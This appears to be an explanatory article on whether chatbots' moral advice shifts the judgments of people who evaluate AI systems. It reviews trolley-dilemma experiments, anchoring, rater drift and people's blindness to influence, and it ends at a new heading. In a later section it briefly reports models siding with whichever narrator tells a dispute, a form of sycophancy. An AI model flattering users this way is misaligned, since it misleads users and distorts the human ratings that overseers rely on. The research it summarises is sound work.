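# How AI moral advice influences the people who evaluate it

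## Why does it matter whether an AI system influences the people who rate it?

Chatbots and other AI systems give moral advice when they recommend or defend one side of a moral question, with or without reasons. Developers and researchers often ask people to judge how good this advice is. A person who judges an AI system's answers in an evaluation is a rater. A group of raters whose judgments the evaluators combine into one result is a panel, and the AI system that produced the answers is the system under evaluation. Moral advice can change a reader's mind, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found with members of the American public. If raters react the same way, the system's grade partly reflects its influence on them.

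Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, ran a typical rating exercise. They collected yes-or-no answers to 60 scenarios, with short written justifications, from people and from older OpenAI language models. Then 230 new participants evaluated a selection of the answers. In one scenario, the question is whether it is appropriate to push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. A rater reads the scenario and an answer ("yes", with a few lines of reasons), then records whether she agrees with the yes and whether she agrees with the reasons.

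Treating a rater's agreement as a measure of the system assumes that she judges it by her own standard, and would have held the same view of pushing if the answer had been "no" or if she had read no answer. That may be true, or she may have had no settled view until she read the answer, in which case her "agree" partly reflects the system's own view.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of a panel would approve of pushing and half would not, and that reading either answer persuades 15 of every 100 raters to agree with it. A system that recommends pushing would then get 65% agreement, and so would a rival that recommends the opposite. If raters kept their own views, the agreement rates for two opposite verdicts would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 130%, and the extra 30 points don't show which system judges better. Evaluators who tested only one system would see majority agreement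 and couldn't tell from the score that the raters' shift had inflated it.

### Why moral questions are harder to rate than arithmetic

A rater can also misjudge arithmetic. If a system gives 17 × 24 as 418, with confident working, a tired rater may accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves and so adopting its errors. But someone else can redo the multiplication, get 408, and correct the rating.

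Moral dilemmas usually have no answer key. *MoReBench* (2025), a test set of 1,000 moral scenarios, contrasts them with mathematics and computer code because dilemmas "allow for multiple defensible conclusions". In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. Yet 52 of the 69 papers compare the models' verdicts with some reference standard. Those standards come largely from human judgment, from crowdworkers in some papers and experts in others.

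An AI system's influence on its raters is a problem almost regardless of whether moral facts exist. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that benchmarking ethics presupposes moral facts that people can know, and that philosophers dispute whether there are any. But even someone convinced that moral facts exist has no independent list of them to check a rater against. They would have to consult more people, who may also have read the system's answers. Some cases are easy, and Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme ones, but evaluators learn little from asking a panel about those. Panels are more useful for contested cases, where a rater's own view is probably least firm.

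A model's score depends on the standards used to judge it, even when experts set them. For *MoReBench*, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote lists of criteria for good reasoning about each scenario, and an automated judge checks which criteria a response meets. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of these lists break the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those lists and rescored the same responses, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Zhu and Lazar published their changes, but when a system's answers shift the raters' views, the standards change too, possibly without anyone noticing.

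A rater who changes her mind after reading an AI's advice may have found a good argument that raised a consideration she had missed, and raters should be open to such arguments. Influence, as used here, includes changes for the better and for the worse. But a rater's score looks the same whether she learned something or merely went along. Krügel and colleagues randomly gave some people advice in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and gave others advice against it. Both groups faced the same dilemmas, but the first approved of the sacrifice more often. Whichever view is better, the advice left one group further from it than the other.

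### The switch and footbridge dilemmas

Most experiments on AI moral advice use one or both of two dilemmas from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, also called the bridge dilemma, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man onto the track, which kills him and saves the five.

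Both cases weigh one death against five, so utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences for welfare, tend to accept the sacrifice in both, but many other people don't. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, point to two differences that could explain why. On the side track, the one death is a foreseen side effect, whereas on the bridge, the man's body is the means of saving the others. Pushing him also takes personal force. Kantian philosophers object to using a person as a means, which rules out pushing the man but does not as clearly rule out flipping the switch.

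People accept the switch much more readily than the push, but opinion on the push ranges from clear rejection to an even split, depending on who answers. The usual summary that most people reject the push therefore needs qualifying. Awad and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people through a website, and in the average country 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 51% in the footbridge dilemma. The switch was more acceptable in all 42 countries, but the level of acceptance varied a good deal, especially for the footbridge. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The researchers also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to somewhere between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

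Experimenters like these dilemmas because the question takes a yes or a no, earlier research gives a rough idea of how people answer without advice, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. When opinion is near 50%, a modest shift is enough to reverse the majority, so "the advice flipped the majority" can sound more dramatic than the change in percentage points.

Trolley problems are also simpler than the cases usually used to evaluate AI systems. Snoswell and colleagues counted 17 papers that use simple cases such as trolley problems and 53 that use complex ones. The *MoReBench* scenarios average 195 words and cover topics such as healthcare, education and family relationships. Trolley experiments can't show whether a reader would be easier to sway on a complicated workplace case, because there is more to overlook, or harder to sway, because she has lived through something similar.

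### Anchoring, influence, perceived influence and drift

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) credits the idea to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and adds that the pull is greatest when the suggestion is plausible. For instance, a rater scoring how wrong a lie was, from 1 to 10, will probably settle on a higher number if the screen already shows an 8 than if it shows a 3. Anchoring differs from persuasion in that the 8 needs no argument to have this effect. A chatbot's reasoned answer can anchor and persuade at once, and the final judgment doesn't reveal which of the two influenced the rater.

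Raters usually read a dilemma, then the system's answer, and then score that answer. This order can anchor their judgment because the system's answer is the first suggestion they see, and almost any verdict is plausible in a dilemma with two defensible sides. Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers who tagged themes in community conversations, so their results are not evidence about moral raters, but the workers moved strongly toward a model's suggested tags. The model also scored better when the researchers used the workers' resulting tags as the standard.

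Anchoring is a possible cause. The effects that researchers try to measure go by other names:

- Influence is the difference that seeing the advice makes to a person's judgment, measured against different advice or none. Example: 60 of 100 people who read advice to push the man approve of pushing, against 40 of 100 who read advice not to.
- Perceived influence is how much a person believes the advice changed their judgment. Example: one of those 60 says that she would have approved of pushing anyway.
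- Drift is a change in a rater's own moral views toward the system's answers over repeated exposure. Example: a rater who rejected the push in January accepts it in June, after months of scoring a system that favours it.

The same person can't both read an answer and not read it, so experimenters estimate influence by randomly assigning people different advice and comparing the groups. The difference between the groups doesn't show which individuals would have judged differently. If everyone reads some advice, as in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, it also doesn't show whether one answer moved judgments up or the other moved them down. Finding that out requires a group that reads no advice.

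Perceived influence is easier to measure than actual influence because researchers can ask people about it. Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Even participants who answered sincerely could only guess, because they had already seen the advice.

Of the three, drift takes the most work to detect. Evaluators have to ask the same raters a fixed moral question, called a reference case, repeatedly over weeks or months. They also need a comparison group that hasn't been reading the system's answers, because people change their minds about moral questions for many other reasons. A five-minute experiment like the one by Krügel and colleagues can't detect drift.

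These quantities are kept separate because one can be large while another is small. If influence is large and perceived influence is small, asking raters whether they feel swayed is a poor safeguard. Influence might vanish once the answer is off the screen, in which case there would be no drift. Or a shift too small to detect in one session might add up over a thousand sessions.

### Judging the dilemma, the verdict or the reasoning

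"Rating moral answers" can mean several different tasks. A person may judge what the bystander in the dilemma should do, whether the system's verdict is right, or how good its reasoning is. Good reasoning identifies the considerations that matter and weighs them sensibly, whatever it concludes. Someone firmly against pushing can therefore mark the verdict "push" as wrong and still rate the reasoning highly.

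Most experiments on influence ask people to judge the dilemma themselves. Krügel and colleagues asked participants for their own verdict on the trolley problem, and a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), asks "What do you think is the right thing to do?" Most evaluations in which raters read a system's answers ask them to judge its verdict or its reasoning. Garcia and colleagues asked about both, in separate questions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) has raters score the "intuitive correctness/credibility" of AI-written reasoning from 1 (flawed) to 4 (convincing). Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 27 assess the quality of reasoning, nearly all with human judges.

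Another common kind of evaluation compares a model with reference labels. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had human annotators and models label the same 500 items under the same instructions, then counted how often each model matched the human majority. The annotators judged the scenarios, not the models' answers, so a model could influence them only if someone showed them its output before they labeled the items, or if they consulted a chatbot on their own.

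The findings about the dilemma carry over more readily to rating a system's verdict than to rating its reasoning. A rater who has come to favour pushing will naturally agree with a system that recommended it, although the participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and trained raters may be harder to persuade. In a check on *MoReBench*, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and an automated judge with a checklist gave the two sets almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55, so it is possible to credit good reasoning on either side. But a human rater who relies on intuitive credibility has much more room to let her opinion of the conclusion affect her opinion of the argument.

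Evaluators sometimes combine separate judgments in one measure. Garcia and colleagues averaged their two agreement questions into one number, so a score of 0.5 can mean that the rater accepts the verdict but rejects the reasons, or the reverse. Raters in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) compared pairs of moral evaluations on ten questions of quality, including which response they agreed with more. In a composite like that, an answer that persuades a rater about the dilemma can also score higher on quality.

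Scoring reasoning separately from verdicts seems worthwhile. Machidon and colleagues found that the strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of verdicts but gave a noticeably different mix of moral grounds. The human annotators also agreed with one another on 88% of verdicts but didn't agree much about grounds. When they named the principles at stake in everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The verdict and overlap measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people hold a looser standard for reasons than for verdicts, and a looser standard may well be easier to shift.

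Researchers are nonetheless starting to evaluate moral reasoning, and they have good reason to, because a model could imitate it without any stable competence underneath. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) break moral reasoning into several dimensions and assess each one. Evaluating reasoning makes it harder to get human judgments that the system hasn't influenced. Evaluators can record a rater's verdict on a dilemma before she sees the system's answer and then compare the two, but she has to read the system's reasoning to judge it, and reading it could influence her judgment.

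## Does contradictory advice from a chatbot change people's moral judgments?

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in different words, opening a new conversation each time so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, the preprint of the study (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), reports that ChatGPT "would randomly argue for or against the sacrifice" as they rephrased the question. They kept three answers on each side for an experiment.

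The wording of the question changed every time, so it's unclear whether the wording or chance produced the reversals. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so even an identical question can get a different answer. The paper also doesn't report how many answers fell on each side. Neither gap affects the experiment, which only needed plausible advice in both directions from one source.

A week later, they recruited 1,851 US residents for an online survey that took about five minutes and paid $1.25. Each participant read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma and a screenshot of one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was the right thing to do. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others were told that it came from a "moral advisor", with no mention of ChatGPT. The experimenters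 randomly assigned participants to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three texts for each direction. The same texts served for both dilemmas because ChatGPT had answered a general question about sacrificing one life to save five, so participants had to apply the advice to their specific dilemma themselves.

### Why the advice had to point both ways

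Suppose the experimenters had advised everyone to push, and 60% had then approved of pushing. They would need to know how many people would have approved anyway to tell whether the advice had influenced anyone. They also couldn't call the approval a mistake, because the dilemma has no established correct answer.

Giving people opposite advice avoids both problems. If readers ignore the advice, those advised to push and those advised not to will approve of pushing at about the same rate, whatever that rate is and whichever answer is correct. A gap too large to be due to chance therefore means the advice influenced readers. Because one chatbot wrote all six texts, the gap can't come from one side having a more reputable author.

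The contradiction also casts doubt on the value of the advice, since ChatGPT might have reversed its recommendation if someone had asked again. But it would be unfair to call the participants who followed it gullible, because each of them saw only one answer and so didn't see the contradiction.

### What the advice did

The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas. Krügel and colleagues report the effects as z statistics, which divide the size of an effect by its uncertainty. A value above about 2 would rarely arise by chance. In the switch dilemma, z was 3.76 when participants knew that ChatGPT was the source and 3.74 when they believed the source was a moral advisor. In the footbridge dilemma, the values were 5.37 and 9.94. All four p-values are below 0.001.

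On the footbridge, the advice reversed the majority. The follow-up by the same three researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gives the percentages and also repeats the experiment with 1,269 people in May 2023, using the footbridge dilemma and two of the original texts:

| Experiment | Named source | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to push | Gap in points |
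|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| December 2022 | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the effect is almost the same whether or not people know that a chatbot wrote the advice. Their results support this for the switch dilemma (z = 0.49 for the difference between the sources, p = 0.622), but less clearly for the footbridge dilemma. There, the gap was 17 points smaller when participants knew that the source was ChatGPT (p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). In May 2023 it was 14 points smaller, although the differences between the sources were again not significant. Disclosure may well weaken the influence somewhat, but a gap of 38 or 43 points is still very large, and 80% of the first study's participants said they would have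 judged the same way without the advice.

### Who was left out of the analysis

The 2022 results include only 767 of the 1,851 participants, or 41%. After giving their judgment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who got either wrong. They had a sensible reason, since someone who never took in the advice can't show how it affects people who read it.

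Participants answered the questions after making their judgments, so their judgments could have affected their answers. People who followed the advice may have remembered it better than those who dismissed it, and others who had forgotten the advice may have guessed that it matched their own view.

A filter like this can create a gap even when the advice has no influence. Suppose 100 people read advice to push and another 100 read advice not to, and 40 in each group approve of pushing, just as they would have without advice. Suppose also that 60% of the people whose view matches the advice pass the check, but only 30% of those whose view conflicts with it. The group advised to push would then keep 24 people who approve and 18 who don't, which is 57% approval. The group advised not to push would keep 12 who approve and 36 who don't, which is 25%. The gap would be 32 points, and the analysis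 would keep 45% of the sample, close to the share that Krügel and colleagues kept.

By the same arithmetic, selection could account for the whole footbridge result only if participants who agreed with the advice were about 2.3 times as likely to pass the check as those who disagreed, and about 3.5 times as likely in the groups with a moral advisor. Selection that strong seems unlikely. But much weaker selection would still inflate a real effect, so the percentages in the table are probably best read as upper estimates for a general audience.

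The researchers had preregistered the exclusion, publicly committing to it before collecting the data, so they couldn't have tried several rules and kept the one with the most striking result. But preregistration doesn't remove any bias caused by the rule itself. Analysing all 1,851 people would remove that bias, but it would also dilute the effect by including people who hadn't read the text properly. The 2023 replication used the same rule, so its close match with the earlier percentages isn't evidence that the rule was unbiased.

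The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show which set of texts changed people's judgments. Participants read a fixed transcript once and couldn't reply, which is an artificial way to use a chatbot. But raters in an evaluation often read a fixed answer too, so in this respect the setup resembles a rating session quite well, although the participants were not trained raters.

### A Japanese experiment with a different result

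Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, aimed to add the missing comparison with people who had read no advice. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas unaided. Pulling the lever was approved by 50.5%, and pushing by 22.5%. In February, another 1,814 people in Japan took part in the main experiment, which had four tasks: the same two dilemmas, a choice between money now and more money later, and a choice between a male and a female surgeon. Each person faced one task, with advice in one of two directions from either ChatGPT or an expert, which makes 16 conditions of roughly 113 people.

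For this experiment, Ikeda asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to argue for each option, so the advice didn't come from a chatbot contradicting itself. Ikeda had eight students rate the texts so that both sides would be about equally persuasive. Participants then read the dilemma and the advice, and chose.

In the switch dilemma, people's answers shifted in the direction of the advice, whether it came from ChatGPT or the expert. The five groups received either no advice or advice for or against from one of the two sources. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association between group and answer from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.264 (p < 0.001). In the footbridge dilemma, V was only 0.092, and chance would often produce differences this large between the groups (p = 0.306).

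The group without advice is the weakest part of the design. Its members answered a few weeks earlier and completed all four tasks in one survey, whereas people in the main experiment completed only one. Any difference between them and the advised groups might therefore come from the other questions, the recruitment, or something else unrelated to advice. The comparison between people who read advice for the sacrifice and people who read advice against it is sounder, because Ikeda assigned those people at random. Ikeda also describes no memory check like the one Krügel and colleagues used, so that concern doesn't apply to the switch result.

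The control condition in Ikeda's study can't explain why the footbridge results differed so much, although Ikeda writes that the lack of an effect came to light only because the study had one. The American result is a gap between two groups who both read advice, and adding a third group without advice could neither create nor remove that gap. In Japan, the advised groups hardly differed from one another. With groups of Ikeda's size, a gap of 63% against 25% would have produced a chi-square (the statistic behind these p-values) of around 65, but the actual value was 4.8. A test across five groups could easily miss a modest effect, but not one that large.

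Ikeda also suggests that reasoned advice does little to overcome people's revulsion at pushing someone off a bridge, and that this may be especially true in Japan. Other explanations are possible. The American participants' views on pushing may have been more evenly divided to begin with, leaving more people open to persuasion, or the memory check may have inflated the American figure. The two studies differ in country, language, texts and exclusions, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

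Together, the two experiments suggest that a short text from a chatbot can shift judgments about the switch dilemma, where opinion is divided or only moderately one-sided. Their results for the footbridge dilemma conflict. The switch result is arguably more relevant to a panel, since panels are most useful for contested cases. However, these were one-off survey answers, which may not generalize to the ratings of people who evaluate moral advice as a job.

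### Later experiments

Another experiment from Japan makes Ikeda's explanation less convincing. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) first asked 56 younger and 74 older adults for their judgment. They then showed each person a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite side, had them read the argument aloud, and asked again. In the switch dilemma 32% changed sides, and in the footbridge dilemma 37% did.

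There were more footbridge reversals than people who had approved of pushing at the start, so at least 13 of the 95 people who had rejected pushing must have come to accept it. Japanese participants are therefore not immune to argument on this dilemma. But everyone in the experiment saw a counterargument, so the 37% doesn't measure influence the way a difference between two randomly assigned groups would. Some people would have changed their answer anyway when asked again. Reminding participants of their answer, showing them an argument against it and then asking again also hints fairly strongly that they should change it.

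In the first experiment of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group's judgments moved from where they had started toward its chatbot's principles, which suggests that advice can shift people's judgments in either direction.

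In a Moscow study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some participants first heard answers from a recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system. Others joined a video call with six people secretly working for the experimenters, and heard four of them answer before giving their own judgment. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what people normally consider right. When the supposed AI added a sentence or two of reasons, it swayed participants about as much as the group on the call did. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the main analysis compares the influenced groups with each other rather than with the control group, and the paper's description of its conformity index is confusing. As described, the index counts closeness to answers derived from the control group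 as conformity, even though the voice and the actors were supposed to contradict that group.

None of these experiments involved a decision with real consequences. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did, with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won a lottery. Talking it over with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person didn't change what they decided. So people who change their verdict on an imaginary trolley may not change what they do with their money. However, a panel's ratings also have no real consequences for the raters, so they are more like hypothetical verdicts than donation decisions.

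### Do current models still contradict themselves?

The December 2022 version of ChatGPT is now outdated. In their follow-up, Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT could since recognise the trolley problem and no longer gave answers favouring either side.

But whether a model takes a side depends a good deal on how someone asks. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) demanded a yes or no. They sent the same question 1,000 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It told them to pull the lever in 41.5% of its answers and not to in 30.7%, and in the rest it evaded the question or refused. The wording never changed, so chance alone could reverse the advice. Asked the same question, o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time. On the footbridge question, it was o1-mini's advice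 that varied. It said yes in 40.1% of its answers and no in 19.4%, and refused in a third, while GPT-4o never recommended pushing.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with the same version of GPT-4o and found that its answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, 30% of the answers were in favor of pulling the lever. Nine days later, 14% of the answers to the same question were. Himmelreich suspects the cause was a change in the software that OpenAI runs around the model, such as its safety filters.

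The wording affected the answers far more than the date did. When Himmelreich replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it is morally permissible, the yes rate rose from 14% to 99%. Describing the scenario instead of naming it brought the rate to 100%. The original rate was low mostly because 69% of the answers were refusals or evasions, while only 17% were a no. Two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, approved of pulling the lever in 86% to 100% of their answers under all of these wordings. Their answers about the footbridge case varied much more. For instance, o3-mini approved of pushing in 2% of its answers to the original question, which it usually refused to answer, and in 71% when the question described the scene.

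More recent models seem more consistent. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, three times each, with extra reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. No model's yes-or-no verdict varied between the three runs on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios in either setting. Ten of the cases came in two wordings, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the classic trolley cases are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the models may be repeating a familiar answer. But the random reversals of 2022 seem to have become uncommon, at least on short, well-known dilemmas with a fixed answer format.

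Each model was more consistent with itself than with the others. All five approved of pulling the switch, but at least one disagreed with the others on 21 of the 100 scenarios, including variants of the footbridge dilemma.

A chatbot that gives consistent advice may be a bigger problem for a panel of raters than one that contradicts itself. With contradictory advice, some raters read one answer and some read the opposite, so their shifts partly cancel out when evaluators average the ratings. A chatbot that always gives the same verdict would push every exposed rater in the same direction. The raters would then agree with one another more, and evaluators could easily take that agreement as a sign of reliability.

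Models still give contradictory answers on longer and messier cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models on everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is hardly more than noise, since the models' verdicts changed 4% to 13% of the time when the same question was repeated. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) also found that GPT, Mistral and Llama models contradicted their earlier answers, even when all the answers were supposed to follow a single school of ethics.

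Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to keep its verdict when the order of presentation changed. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, it still sided with the narrator in both versions of the same conflict in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before the training. So if one rater reads the husband's account of a quarrel and another reads the wife's, the same system may well advise the first that the husband is right and the second that the wife is.

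## Do people notice the influence, and does warning them help?

After participants in the 2022 experiment judged the trolley dilemmas, Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without it, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much a chatbot influences them. That is probably right, but the 80% figure is weak evidence for it.

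### Why the 80% proves little on its own

Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of the sacrifice after reading advice for it, and 40 of another 100 approve after reading advice against it. If 50 in each group would have approved without any advice, the advice may have changed only 10 people's minds in each group. There would then be a 20-point gap between the groups, even though 90% of people could truthfully say that the advice made no difference to their judgment.

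The real gap in the footbridge dilemma was larger, at 38 points with ChatGPT as the named source (63% against 25%), but the same arithmetic applies. Changing the judgments of an average of 19 people in 100 would produce that gap, so 81% could truthfully say that they would have judged the same way without the advice. When the advice came from a "moral advisor", the gap was 55 points and that share was about 72%. These calculations assume that nobody moved away from the advice. If some people did, it changed more judgments than this. Still, the 80% reported for the whole sample isn't far from what people with perfect self-knowledge might have said.

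The hypothetical verdicts are more revealing. If someone said she would have judged the same way without the advice, her hypothetical verdict is the same as her actual one. If she said she wouldn't have, it is the opposite. In the made-up example, the gap between the groups would close if everyone knew exactly how the advice had affected them. The 10 people whom the advice persuaded to approve of the sacrifice would say they would otherwise have rejected it, so hypothetical approval in their group would be 50 instead of 60. In the other group, the 10 people persuaded to reject the sacrifice would say they would otherwise have approved of it, so hypothetical approval would be 50 instead of 40.

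In the experiment, the verdicts that people thought they would have given without advice still differed according to the advice they had read. This was true in both dilemmas, whether or not people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT (p < 0.01 in all four comparisons). The difference was measurably smaller than in their actual verdicts in only one comparison, the footbridge dilemma with advice attributed to a moral advisor. Because the advice was assigned at random, the groups should have given similar verdicts without it, so some people must have been wrong about how they would have judged.

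Twenty percent of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice. If 20% of the people in the footbridge groups advised by ChatGPT had followed the advice and later recognized its effect, hypothetical approval would have been 43% in one group and 45% in the other, leaving almost no gap. The gap hardly shrank, so either far fewer than 20% of those groups reported any influence, or many of the people who did report it had gone against the advice. Someone who went against it would have rejected pushing after reading advice to push, and then said that she would have approved if nobody had advised her. A few people may really react like that, but others may have misread a slightly tricky question. The 20% is a figure for the whole sample, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

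### Why people expect others to be swayed more

The difference between 80% and 67% fits the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in other people than in oneself. A common explanation is that we judge other people by what we know about human behaviour in general but judge ourselves by looking inward, which can't reveal an influence we aren't conscious of.

The 79% also suggests that participants were overconfident. If "more ethical than the others" means more ethical than the typical participant, only about half of the sample can be right. Krügel and colleagues propose that people who are overconfident about their moral judgment will also underestimate a chatbot's effect on it. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show that the people who felt more ethical were the same ones who denied being influenced.

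The 13-point difference is also fairly small, and a yes-or-no question about a group is hard to answer for participants who think the advice swayed some people but not most. Most participants expected that neither they nor the others would have judged differently without the advice. Their main mistake may have been to underestimate how much a short text can influence anyone, and to a lesser extent how much it influenced them in particular.

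### Failing to notice, saving face or reconstructing a view

At least three things could explain why the hypothetical verdicts followed the advice. Some people may have been leaning one way after reading the dilemma, changed their minds when they read the advice, and not noticed the change. Some may have noticed it but claimed the verdict was theirs all along because they wanted to look consistent. Others may never have had a separate view to remember. When the experimenters asked what they would have thought without the advice, they would have had to construct an answer, and their current opinion was the obvious basis for it.

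A long line of research supports the idea that people fail to notice what shapes their judgments. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces the question to a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, "Telling more than we can know". They argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and, when asked for an explanation, give one that seems plausible. Stage magicians rely on something similar when they "force" a card on a spectator, who then reports having chosen it freely.

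An experiment on moral opinions shows how easily people can construct a view they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The experimenters then asked them to read out three of their answers and explain them, but had used a hidden strip of paper and glue to reverse the wording of two of these statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

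Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one of their two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to notice when their opinion was extreme, but still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen a 1 or a 9.

Embarrassment might explain part of this, since it is awkward to tell a stranger that your own form is wrong. But Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Ticking the wrong box is also a common mistake, which should make it easier to admit. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and counted anyone who claimed to have felt that something was wrong as having noticed. People had so much encouragement to report a suspicion that embarrassment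 probably doesn't explain all of the missed reversals.

The comparison with ChatGPT's readers is limited because the people in the park were shown false evidence about their own answers, in what seemed to be their own handwriting, and ChatGPT's readers were not. But both groups had to work out what they thought from the evidence they had. When a reader has just decided that pushing the man is right, that decision is good evidence that she is the kind of person who would say so.

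Krügel and colleagues also offer some evidence that people rationalize after the fact. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, people who had followed a reasoned text rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 when they believed ChatGPT wrote it and 3.79 when they believed a moral advisor did. But they gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the advisor (2.79 against 3.19). The researchers think people followed the advice first and then looked for a justification, and that those who couldn't point to ChatGPT's authority pointed to its arguments instead.

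However, these ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and random assignment doesn't make those who followed ChatGPT comparable with those who followed the moral advisor. If people follow advice only when they trust the source or find the text convincing, then most of those who follow a source with little authority will have found the text convincing. That would produce the same ratings without any rationalizing.

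### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations by recording people's views in advance. They would ask about the footbridge dilemma in a long questionnaire, wait a few weeks, and then randomly give people advice to push, advice not to push or no advice. After collecting new verdicts, they would ask everyone to recall the earlier one and to say what, if anything, had changed their mind. Half of the participants would earn money for recalling it correctly. The explanations predict different results:

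- If people want to look consistent, most of those who changed their verdict will misreport the earlier one for free but get it right for money.
- If people reconstruct their earlier view, they will misremember it as closer to their new verdict even when a mistake costs them money.
- If people simply fail to notice the influence, they may remember the earlier verdict correctly and know that it has changed, but put the change down to their own reflection and not to the advice.

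The group without advice is necessary because people forget their answers and change their minds anyway. The delay is necessary because people who have just clicked a button to change their answer almost certainly notice that they changed it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then revise their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. This measures influence very cleanly, but without the delay needed to test whether people notice it.

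### Biased writing suggestions

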